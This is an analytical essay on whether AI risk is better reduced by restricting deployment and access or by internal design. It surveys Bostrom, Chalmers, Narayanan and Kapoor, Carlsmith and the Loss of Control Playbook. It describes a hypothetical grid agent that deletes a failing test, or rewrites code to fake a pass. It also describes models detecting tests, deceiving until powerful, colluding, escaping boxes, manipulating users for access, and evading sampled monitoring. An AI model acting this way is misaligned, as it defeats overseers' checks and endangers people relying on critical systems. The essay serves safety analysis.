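# Is the risk from a misbehaving AI system easier to reduce by restricting its deployment or its internal design?

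## Two kinds of restriction and what makes one more tractable

An AI system misbehaves when it acts in ways its developers and users did not want, whatever the cause. People can try to reduce this risk through external restrictions, which limit where people use the system, what it can access and what it may do, or through internal restrictions, which limit the system itself through its architecture, training, abilities or goals. Effort and money are limited, so it matters which kind reduces the risk more for the same resources.

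Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to work on its software. An agent is an AI model combined with ordinary software that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser among the usual tools. The company's agent reads fault reports, edits code, runs tests and installs updates. When one test keeps failing, the agent deletes it and installs the update anyway. The update reaches the programs that open and close circuit breakers.

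The company could have restricted the agent's deployment in several ways. It could have omitted any network connection between the agent's machine and the breakers, which would have removed an affordance (a channel through which a system can affect the world). It could have changed a permission so that the agent could read the live code but not alter it. It could have required an engineer to approve each update. Or it could have kept AI out of grid software altogether, because a grid is a critical system, one whose failure could cause mass harm.

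The model's developer could also have changed the agent's internal design. During training, it could have penalised the model for deleting tests or rewarded it for stopping to ask. It could have left material about grid control out of the training data, or built a model that keeps no memory from one job to the next.

The reason the agent deleted the test matters to only some of these restrictions. Training may have left it disposed to clear fault reports by any means, which would be misalignment, meaning misbehaviour that comes from unintended goals or dispositions. Or it may have just misread the test as obsolete. A better disposition would not have prevented that mistake, but the lack of a network connection protects the breakers in either case. Much of the appeal of external restrictions is that they can work without anyone having to find out the cause.

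### Chalmers's line and Bostrom's

The philosopher David Chalmers drew this distinction in *The singularity* (2010), a paper about what might happen if AI systems began to design better AI systems. In his terms, internal constraints concern an AI's internal structure, and external constraints concern its relations with us. His internal constraints included limits on an AI's values and limits on its cognitive capacities, such as building an AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own. His main external constraint was to run AI systems in a simulated world and observe them from outside, though he thought a sufficiently intelligent system would get out.

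Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, divided the field differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He began with what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which someone who hires an agent, say to buy a house, depends on a person with different interests and better information. A developer is in the same position with an advanced AI. Bostrom identified two approaches to the problem, capability control and motivation selection. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, capability control restricts what the AI can do, while motivation selection shapes its goals.

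*Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a commentary by the legal scholar John Danaher carried by the think tank IEET, describes four main kinds of capability control and four of motivation selection. Among the capability controls, boxing limits the AI's contact with the world. Incentive methods arrange its environment so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting limits its abilities through slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Tripwires shut the project down when a detector or test finds a problem. The motivation selection methods are writing the right rules in directly, giving the AI goals of small scope ("domesticity"), giving it a procedure for working out good norms, and starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and making it more intelligent.

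The distinction between capability control and motivation selection is different from the distinction between external and internal restrictions. Sorting the electricity company's options by each distinction produces different groupings.

| Restriction on the agent | Bostrom's class | Chalmers's class |
|---|---|---|
| No network connection to the breakers | Capability control (boxing) | External |
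| Automatic shutdown if it tries a forbidden connection | Capability control (tripwire) | External |
| Training data without material on grid control | Capability control (stunting) | Internal |
| Training that rewards stopping to ask | Motivation selection | Internal |

Bostrom and Chalmers classify the measure in the third row differently. A model that never learned how grids work has less ability, so Bostrom's scheme groups this measure with locked doors and cut cables. Chalmers treats it as a feature of the AI's own structure.

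Incentive methods are even harder to classify as external or internal. Bostrom imagined an AI that wants only tokens, which are secret strings of numbers that its keepers hand over one at a time and can destroy. The first token brings the AI 99% of the way to its maximum satisfaction, the second covers 99% of what remains, and so on. If R is the satisfaction remaining at some point, the next token is worth 0.99R and all later tokens together are worth only 0.01R. If cheating raises the risk of losing the next token from 1% to 2%, it reduces the AI's expected satisfaction by about 0.0099R. A plot to secure every later token could gain it at most 0.01R, and a cooperative AI would get most of that anyway, so cheating would leave the AI worse off. The keepers control the tokens externally, but this works only on an AI built to want tokens and nothing else. Danaher complained that the method seemed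 to overlap with motivation selection.

Chalmers's distinction is more useful for comparing effort because it roughly separates restrictions by who has to carry them out. The electricity company can cut a cable or withdraw a permission by itself, but it usually can't retrain the model and has to rely on the developer's account of what the training did. Under Bostrom's classes, successes in designing training data would be counted as successes of "restricting what AI can do".

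### How developers train a model

Internal restrictions are harder to apply to an AI model than to an ordinary program because the model has no line of code that specifies what to do when a test fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that current models learn from examples, not from hand-written instructions. A model is a network of very many simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far off it was and adjusts the weights to make the next output a little better.

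In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs this procedure for weeks or months over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, the developer may train it further on chosen examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. The developer may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward is sometimes based on human preferences, and for mathematics and code it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer was right.

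The developer picks the data, the examples and the rewards, and the training procedure finds weights that score well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. In the electricity case, a reward for passing tests might produce a model that repairs code, or one that removes tests, if removal scored just as well during training and no one noticed. With current methods, developers mostly cannot tell which model they have by reading its weights, because the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", according to the report. Chalmers anticipated this difficulty in 2010. He wrote that people who program an AI directly might also install its values directly, but that with an AI that learns, they control only the starting state, the learning algorithm and the learning process.

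After training, the developer combines the model with other components, which may include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. A filter does not change the model's weights, so it is an external restriction even though the developer supplies it.

### What counts as deployment

In everyday use, deploying an AI system means releasing it to the public, but the term can also cover putting it to work at all, including inside the company that made it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that develops it. The paper distinguishes this from development, in which the system exists but does no real work yet.

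The narrow sense of deployment leaves out use inside the company, which is where the newest systems start. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally and may never release some of them, because a firm can gain more by keeping a strong system for its own research than by selling it. Internal systems also face looser restrictions. Kwon and Casper describe companies using "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, and giving internal systems access to the company's private code, permission to change experimental code, and the ability to launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot has.

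Suppose the maker of the electricity company's agent decides that the next version is too risky to sell, but uses it to maintain the software that trains its successors. The maker has restricted deployment completely in the narrow sense, but in the wide sense it has deployed the system somewhere sensitive, with fewer safeguards than a customer would get. Restricting public release looks easy to do and to verify, since a release is hard to hide, but it does little about a system that misbehaves inside the company that made it. The claim that deployment is easier to restrict is interesting only in the wide sense, where it is harder to defend.

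Lawmakers have differed on whether to restrict only AI systems that are released externally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, passed and proposed, and found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release. But the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Kwon and Casper analyse, would apply its enforcement only to systems released externally.

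### Four tests of tractability

Almost any risk would shrink with unlimited effort, so a risk is tractable only if people can reduce it by a worthwhile amount with the effort and money they will actually spend. Four tests help predict whether a restriction will be in place and working when someone needs it.

A restriction is more tractable if it can be stated precisely. "No network connection between this machine and the breakers" is hard to dispute, while almost every part of "Do no harm to customers" is open to interpretation. Danaher gives the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not, through inaction, let a human come to harm. A machine that took this law literally might put everyone into an artificial coma. Each added exception creates new odd cases. External restrictions can be imprecise too. California's law on frontier AI explicitly covers internal use, but Kwon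 and Casper point out that it depends on terms such as "extensively", which it does not define.

A restriction is also more tractable if someone can check compliance with it. An engineer can try to reach the breakers from the agent's machine and see whether the connection fails. To check a disposition, the developer has to put the model through trial situations and hope that they resemble the real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict what happens afterwards, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The company's own engineer can inspect its network, but Kwon and Casper write that a regulator cannot independently establish which systems an AI company runs internally or what they do. They contrast this with nuclear plants in the United States, where government inspectors work on site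 with live monitoring data.

Restrictions on deployment can also give way under pressure. If a storm brings down half the network and the repair needs a software change while the engineer who approves changes is asleep, a manager may give the agent write access until morning. Bostrom expected something similar of developers, who might lose patience with tripwires that kept halting their work, or reject a tight box because it made the system less useful. Competition adds to the pressure, as Chalmers also noted. But internal restrictions give way under pressure too. With the helpful-only models, developers did without a safeguard in the model because it got in the way of their own research.

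The last test is whether a restriction still holds as systems grow more capable. Bostrom thinks stunting poses a dilemma, because an AI hampered too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one hampered too little finds a way around the handicap. Boxes can fail through a channel nobody thought of. His example is a computer with no network connection whose circuits generate radio signals by shuffling electrons. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly just delay a very capable AI, and that a less careful developer can meanwhile overtake whoever relies on them. Whether internal restrictions hold up any better is an open question, since a disposition that held in a weak model may not survive the training that produces a strong one.

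A restriction can pass all four tests and still prevent little harm. For example, a rule that the agent may not send email on Sundays is precise, easy to check and causes little inconvenience, and if the mail server enforces it, it works as well against a clever agent as against a dull one. Estimating how much harm a restriction would prevent is a separate task, and for the rarest and worst outcomes it is mostly guesswork.

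### The strong claim and the weak claim

In its strong form, the case for external restriction says that it suffices. If careful people control further AI research and keep AI systems away from weapons, power grids and the like, it hardly matters how a system is disposed to behave, because it is in no position to do great damage. Something close to this instinct appears in a review of Bostrom's book by Brian Clegg, which the reading group quotes. Clegg thought that Bostrom had given too little thought to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. (The remedy is less comforting when the AI maintains the power station's software.)

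The weak form of the claim is only that external restrictions currently improve safety more for the same effort. On this view, internal work is still worth doing and may one day become the more efficient option. The claim is also compatible with the layered approach that both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Stix and colleagues recommend, in which several imperfect safeguards compensate for one another's weaknesses.

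A single realistic way for a badly disposed system to do great harm despite well-kept external restrictions is enough to refute the strong claim. The weak claim would survive, since restrictions with a known gap may still prevent more harm for the effort than any alternative. To refute the weak claim, a critic has to show either that the same effort put into training would have prevented more harm, or that external restrictions do almost nothing unless the system behaves well. The second argument is the more threatening because, if it is right, work on external restrictions is largely wasted until someone has done the internal work.

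## The argument that safety depends on the setting more than on the system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed recent case for relying on external restrictions. They accept that training a model to behave well reduces harmful and biased outputs, but they hold that the main defences against both misuse and misalignment belong outside the model. Their position is close to the strong claim, except that they oppose tight control over who may develop advanced AI, which other supporters of external restriction treat as half of the programme.

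### From context to control

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that whether a text does harm often depends on facts the model never receives. A phishing email may mention only an urgent deadline and a link to open. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model doesn't see, so a developer could prevent such emails only by stopping the model from writing emails at all. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. The essay cites research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should go where attackers use the outputs, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

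McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Research on the most advanced AI models has mostly focused instead on properties that a model has in every use, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

The title of the 2024 essay slightly overstates its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted on the EA Forum, objects to blanket statements in either direction and recommends deciding where to intervene separately for each risk, but it differs little from the essay on specific cases.

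The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) made the wider argument a year later. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to modify its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, the danger arises in two steps: more capable systems acquire more power, and humans then lose control of the powerful systems. People who worry about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every kind of thinking) usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, the attempt to give a system the intended goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead let capability grow and stop it from turning into power.

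To do that, they need controls that are practical enough for people to keep using. They reject the rule that a human must approve every action, because the human ends up approving actions without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. They find many other methods between that rule and leaving safety to the model. Auditors can test a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards. Monitors can call in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers can halt it automatically at a set threshold. The principle of least privilege, taken from cybersecurity, gives each user or program only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. If the electricity company could undo any update within seconds, the agent's deletion of a failing test would matter much less.

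These methods have to work against the system they control. The argument that they will relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people who are using AI. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, they observe that engineers already build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in overall control.

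Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations would not give important responsibilities to a system that misbehaved in minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. A more cunning system might behave well only until it had gained enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and they think defenders have advantages because they can examine the system's internals and use other AI systems to detect it.

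They therefore conclude that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle it. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurement resolved the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty. In the meantime, they say, the defences that protect infrastructure from malicious people will also protect it from misaligned AI.

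The step from misuse to misalignment is the weakest in the argument. In the phishing case, only the attacker has the harmful plan, so training can't remove it from the model. A misaligned model has the harmful disposition itself, so the developer can at least try to train it out, and the point about missing context gives no reason to expect this to fail. The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse and acknowledges some of this weakness, saying that its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system scores well by means its designers didn't intend.

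The simpler idea that a well-defended power grid resists an attack whoever or whatever mounts it carries over to misalignment. This is plausible for attacks from outside, but the electricity company has given its agent a valid account, and email filters don't stop a user who is already inside. Most of the protection against misalignment therefore has to come from least privilege and monitoring, which do apply to insiders.

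### Who would build the defences

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them that AI would change the economy slowly, but thought its cyber and biological risks might justify extraordinary measures, such as government limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a measure more extraordinary the more it targets harms that have not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main precedent is software security, where freely available tools have for years found flaws in programs on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders adopted them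 widely and had better access to the systems being tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit two difficulties with this approach. In 2025 part of their reassurance was that organisations adopt AI slowly, but in the 2026 essay they grant that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt anything, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. Resilience also requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and private bodies, and they write that the American federal government is not known for competence at such work. They describe restrictions on AI companies as "tractable" by comparison, because the president's administration can impose them alone.

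This weakens the case for favouring external restrictions because they are easy, since the ease of one external measure is no evidence that another is easy. An electricity company can withdraw a permission from its own AI agent in an afternoon. Hardening every hospital and substation in a country is also an external measure, but those sites have thousands of owners, many of them short of money, and the least careful owners stay exposed.

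### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to the 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development accelerates rapidly. The group agrees that control is an important part of a safety plan. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. The group also grants that if AI stays as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, their methods "might work indefinitely". But it expects that within two to ten years, AI systems will begin improving AI research in a loop that ends with systems far more capable than any human.

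The group argues that ordinary security is the wrong model for defending against such a system. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided all threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. In the joke, a good password is enough against everyone except Mossad, which nothing can stop. States that face hostile intelligence services keep their computers secure, but they also try to make sure that their own employees are not working for the other side, which in the case of AI means working on alignment.

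The comparison is fair but incomplete. Because checks on loyalty fail, intelligence agencies also divide secrets into compartments so that one traitor can't reveal everything. So the analogy supports using both kinds of restriction, and it doesn't show that restricting access is pointless when loyalty is in doubt. How much weight the Mossad half of the analogy deserves depends on whether AI systems will become that much more capable than their overseers.

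Some of the disagreement is about present facts, most clearly about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute much of the delay to safety concerns. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The AI Futures Project answers that individuals have started using AI without waiting for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

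Both sets of figures can be true. Someone who asks one question a week may count as having "used" AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, which came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. For safety, though, average use matters less than whether anyone gives a system important access before it has been shown to be reliable, since one reckless operator may be enough to cause harm. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the group describes as untested. The company took it down briefly and then restored it. A chatbot posting abuse is very different from an agent running a power grid, but the AI Futures Project has the stronger argument on this point, because the episode counts against the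 claim that organisations reliably test a system in minor roles first.

It also points to a gap in the scope of the 2025 essay, which excludes military AI on the grounds that it needs a separate and deeper analysis. The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the adopters that matter most, and notes that the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Because the essay's account of cautious adoption leaves out the institutions that own weapons, it is limited as evidence on whether people can keep AI away from them.

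Most of the remaining disagreement is about forecasts. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why ability should stop at the human level, and notes that better methods have since overtaken the best human forecasters of the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. In remarks quoted by the publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan went further and said that even self-improving AI would not break the normal pattern. The AI Futures Project answers that its own forecast also shows a gradual rise, but a very steep one.

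If AI systems remain roughly as capable as people with AI tools, both sides expect external control to greatly reduce the risk. If the systems become far more capable, the AI Futures Project expects external control to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor make no prediction for that case, writing that they do not claim progress will stop at the stage they describe and do not know what comes after it. Their case for control therefore covers a period of unknown length.

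Even if everyone shared the same forecast, they would still disagree about how to act under uncertainty. The AI Futures Project rejects the category of speculative risk. It says that forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely: on the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. It also recalls that in the opening weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, some commentators treated the lack of proof that the virus would spread worldwide as a reason not to prepare. The objection is sound against anyone who infers that a speculative risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition doesn't support that inference, though their policy of putting such risks second comes close to relying on it.

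### Law instead of values

The economist Robin Hanson defends a version of the external approach that relies more on institutions than on engineering. People live safely among strangers whose values they don't share because law makes it worthwhile for everyone to keep the peace. Hanson thinks the same could hold for AI systems. He compares the conflict between humans and machines to the ordinary conflict between generations, in which the old hold property and the young become more able. The young don't have to share a retired woman's tastes to respect her savings. They have a reason to respect them because they rely on the same law in their dealings with one another. On this view, preserving a good legal order matters more than getting an AI's values exactly right.

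Chalmers answered Hanson in his reply to 26 commentaries on *The singularity*. He objects that the comparison with generations fails when one party is far stronger than the other. Humans may have nothing to offer far stronger AI systems that the systems couldn't take, and the systems would have little reason to obey a law that nobody could enforce against them. They might still obey it if they had suitable values, but then safety would depend on those values.

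The objection is strong for the systems Chalmers had most in mind, the most advanced of which would surpass the cleverest humans in intelligence by as much as humans surpass mice. The objection is much weaker for a system that runs on rented computers, needs working passwords and stops if nobody pays the bill. People can detect what such a system does and switch it off.

Even so, law may not work on a weaker AI system in the way Hanson describes. A fine or a prison sentence deters people because it would disrupt their plans, and an AI agent may have no plans beyond its current task. The law can more easily influence the company that runs the agent, which has money to lose and can cut off the agent's access. So for systems that are not far stronger than people, Hanson's emphasis on institutions holds up against Chalmers's objection, but mostly as a case for liability and regulation of owners.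 Law can work as a bargain between humans and machines, as Hanson describes it, only if the machines have something to gain, which depends partly on their motives.

### Options and motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats an AI system's options and motives within one framework. He defines going rogue as seeking to gain or keep power in ways that nobody intended. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he assumes a system that plans, understands its situation and cares to some extent about the results of its actions. Such a system goes rogue when its best rogue option beats its best alternative.

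His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She weighs how much she wants the money, how likely she is to get it, how much she would dislike what she had to do along the way, and how bad it would be to get caught. On the other side is how content she is with her job. In symbols, which are not Carlsmith's, let p be the chance of success, S the value of success to her, F the badness of failure, c the unpleasantness of the steps, and N the value of staying honest. She steals if

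p·S − (1 − p)·F − c > N.

With the invented values S = 100, F = 50, c = 5 and N = 20, theft is her better option only if p is above 0.5. Better locks reduce p. If the company treats her better and N rises to 50, the threshold rises to 0.7. It would also be 0.7 if N stayed at 20 but her upbringing had made her more averse to stealing, so that c was 35. A change to her circumstances can therefore have the same effect as a change to her character. Carlsmith calls the corresponding approaches for AI "option control" and "motivation control", and observes that societies combine them against crime by making it hard to commit and by teaching children that it is wrong.

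The inequality also shows why an overwhelmingly strong system is a special case. If p is close to 1, the term for failure almost vanishes. If the system has many routes to success, it can pick one whose steps it doesn't mind, so c is also small. The result then depends on whether S exceeds N, and even a slight preference for having power is enough to satisfy the inequality. Carlsmith thinks that classic arguments about AI risk focused on this case, and that without such dominance the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will try to take it" needs much more support. He still worries about the weaker case, though. If people rely on some powerful AI systems to keep others in check, the systems might cooperate against the people, or each might independently stop following instructions.

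Like Bostrom's capability control, option control includes some internal restrictions, such as limits on a system's abilities. But most of the measures in Carlsmith's later essay, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, concern the system's environment, and his judgement of them is directly relevant to the dispute between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor.

The main difficulty, in his view, is that an advanced system might find strategies that people could not anticipate, or recognise while it carried them out. Overseers also have limited time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they examine a random tenth of an agent's actions and would recognise any bad one they saw. If a plot takes 100 suspicious actions, they will almost certainly catch it. If it takes three, the chance that they examine none of them is 0.9³, or about 73%. Checks that take a day would also come too late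 to stop a plot that takes an hour.

For these reasons Carlsmith considers option control most promising for "earlier, not-yet-superintelligent systems". He thinks that by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence, they will probably also need a mature science of shaping its motives. He allows that a hardened environment could in principle hold even a superintelligence, but building that environment would require superhuman help from AI systems that people had some other reason to trust. His more practical hope is to restrict systems of roughly human ability well enough to get useful work out of them, including work on the science of shaping motives.

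Rewards for cooperation, such as Bostrom's tokens, have the same limit. People would need to know what the system wants, reward only cooperation they can verify, and make the promise of a reward believable. Carlsmith expects such deals to make little difference to a system that already dominates humanity and more to one that doesn't. The same boundary limits Chalmers's objection to Hanson.

### How much restricting access can achieve

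A simple formula shows what is at stake if a system can obtain access that nobody gave it. For one AI system over some fixed period, let

Risk = m × r × f,

where m is the chance that the system attempts serious harm, r is the chance that it has the means, and f is the chance that nobody stops it. A system can have the means in two ways. Let g be the chance that people granted it the necessary access, and e the chance that it gets access anyway if they did not. Then

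r = g + (1 − g)e.

Suppose m = 0.02 and f = 0.2, and a company restricts deployment firmly enough that g falls from 0.5 to 0.05. These numbers are invented, and only the relations between them matter.

| Granted access (g) | Access anyway (e) | Means (r) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0020 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.0028 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.00172 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0016 |

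If the system can never get access by itself, the restriction removes 90% of the risk. If e is 0.4, the same restriction removes about 39%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

Risk = m × f × [e + g(1 − e)].

Restricting granted access until g is zero lowers the risk only to m × e × f, which is 0.0016 in this example.

This changes how external restriction compares with work on the system itself. With e = 0, halving m from 0.02 to 0.01 would cut the risk from 0.0020 to 0.0010, a much smaller reduction than the tenfold cut in g achieves. With e = 0.4, halving m would cut the risk from 0.0028 to 0.0014, a larger reduction than withdrawing all granted access achieves. The difficulty of each change still matters, because withdrawing a permission may take an afternoon, while nobody may know how to halve m or how to tell that they had.

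Developers and operators can also reduce e, often through external measures such as better password and network protection. With g at 0.05, cutting e from 0.4 to 0.1 would reduce the risk from 0.00172 to 0.00058. The less access people grant, the more of the remaining risk depends on e, so a company that has already restricted its agent's permissions has more to gain from containment than one that hasn't. A large e is therefore a reason to combine permission limits with other external restrictions.

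The formula assumes that m, e and f are independent, which is probably false. A system that is both misaligned and very capable would be more likely to attempt harm, to get around a missing permission and to avoid detection. Suppose that nine systems in ten never attempt harm, while the tenth has m = 0.2, e = 0.9 and f = 0.8. With suitable values of e and f for the harmless nine, the averages over all ten are still 0.02, 0.4 and 0.2. But with g at 0.05, the average risk is about 0.0145, more than eight times the figure calculated from the averages, and raising g back to 0.5 would increase it only to 0.0152. Restricting access barely reduces the risk in this case, because the one system that might attempt harm can usually get around a missing permission.

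Carlsmith's framework implies a dependence in the other direction. If a system weighs its chances of success, reducing g, e or f makes a rogue plan less attractive and so also reduces m, which means the formula understates the value of external restriction. This effect doesn't apply to systems that don't weigh their chances, such as an agent that harms a grid because it misread a test. Strictly, such a mistake falls outside m, which covers only attempts. For plain mistakes like this, e should be close to zero because the agent has no reason to go around a restriction, and withdrawing access works about as well as the first two rows of the table suggest.

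The other large assumption is that people have a complete list of the systems through which an AI could do serious harm. The value of g covers only access to the systems on that list. Weapons, power grids and payment networks are obvious entries, but the AI Futures Project mentions a case that few people would have included. When the United States announced new tariffs in 2025, several news outlets reported that the rates resembled what popular chatbots recommended. The government denied having used AI, and the truth is unclear. If an official did take the figures from a chatbot, the chatbot affected world trade even though it had access only to a conversation.

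## Limiting access to weapons and other critical systems

Keeping AI away from dangerous systems requires a list of those systems and a way to decide what counts as access to them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a method for both in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). They wrote it for officials and companies that want to act before researchers agree on how dangerous AI systems are.

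Loss of control means, roughly, that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and assessed 40 scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to plot by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. Eight of these would cause great damage that people could eventually contain, and the other four would cause permanent harm, such as human extinction. The *Playbook* sets aside minor incidents, such as when an OpenAI agent bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

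The *Playbook* focuses on a system's surroundings because researchers know too little about the system itself. They haven't agreed which abilities and dispositions a system would need to cause loss of control, which smaller abilities make these up, or how strong any of them would have to be. They disagree, for example, about whether the system would need to be able to copy itself. Companies also define their danger thresholds differently. In 2025 Anthropic defined one threshold by whether AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind defined a similar one by whether AI had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A regulator couldn't convert one into the other, and neither gives guidance on handling a system with several moderately dangerous abilities.

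This reasoning shows that internal restrictions are hard to specify, but not that external ones work. Choosing external restrictions can still require some knowledge of the system. To judge what an agent might do with a web browser, someone needs to know roughly how good it is at exploiting flaws in websites. But a company that decides its agent doesn't need a browser can leave that question open, because removing the browser blocks that route however skilled the agent is.

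### From the setting to the permissions

The first step in the *Playbook* is to classify the deployment context, which combines an environment with a use. In the same military environment, a malfunction would do little damage in an AI system that transcribes old documents but could kill people in a targeting system. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if malfunctions would probably have severe effects and if complexity or lack of time would let one failure set off others. Their initial list contains critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They also want deployers to trace how a failure could spread to connected systems, including those without AI. They would refuse deployment in a few contexts, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

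The electricity company's agent works in a high-stakes context. One bad update could open many circuit breakers at once and overload the remaining lines before an engineer had read the first alarm. The stakes would be much lower if the company used the agent only on its billing website and the billing computers had no route to the breakers.

In the second step, the company lists the agent's affordances, asks whether the task needs each one, and considers every action each one makes possible. In the third step, it applies the principle of least privilege, cutting the permissions on the remaining affordances to the minimum the task needs. For the electricity company, the result might look like this.

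| Affordance | Does the task need it? | What else it makes possible | What the company leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault reports | Yes | An outsider could plant instructions in a report | Permission to read, not change |
| Program code | Yes | Deleting tests, altering the breaker programs | Permission to edit a separate copy, but not the tests |
| Test computer | Yes | Running programs that search the company's network | Permission to run the tests, with no outside connection |
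| Installation tool | No, an engineer can install updates | Putting faulty code on live breakers | Nothing |
| Web browser | Rarely | Sending out company data, downloading other tools | An offline copy of the manuals |
| Email account | No | Persuading staff to grant more access | Nothing |

The permissions in the second row would have stopped the agent from deleting the failing test, but not from rewriting the program so that the test passed while the fault remained, because editing the program is the agent's job. An engineer would have to notice the trick when reviewing the update. Minimum permissions therefore don't protect the company from harm the agent can do within its assigned work, and that harm can be larger when the work is more important.

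The last row reflects a warning in the *Playbook* that more advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting affordances and permissions. The company could send every request for further access to someone who doesn't work with the agent and gains nothing if it finishes its jobs sooner. Stix and colleagues also recommend repeating the exercise at fixed intervals and whenever the risk changes. A new version of the model would call for a repeat, since a permission that was harmless for a clumsy agent to have may be dangerous for a skilled one to have.

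How critical a setting is mostly determines how much damage an AI system's failure does, while the system's access determines which failures can affect anything important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives a reason for caution in critical settings even when a system has done well elsewhere. It describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at hard tasks and fail at some that look easier, such as recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. That failure might delay a billing department's work by a day, but in a control room the agent might keep issuing commands based on its first mistake. Tests before deployment don't settle whether a system is safe in such a setting, partly because models now more often exploit loopholes in the tests, so a company has reason to start a new system where mistakes do little damage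 and widen its access slowly.

### Human control of nuclear launches

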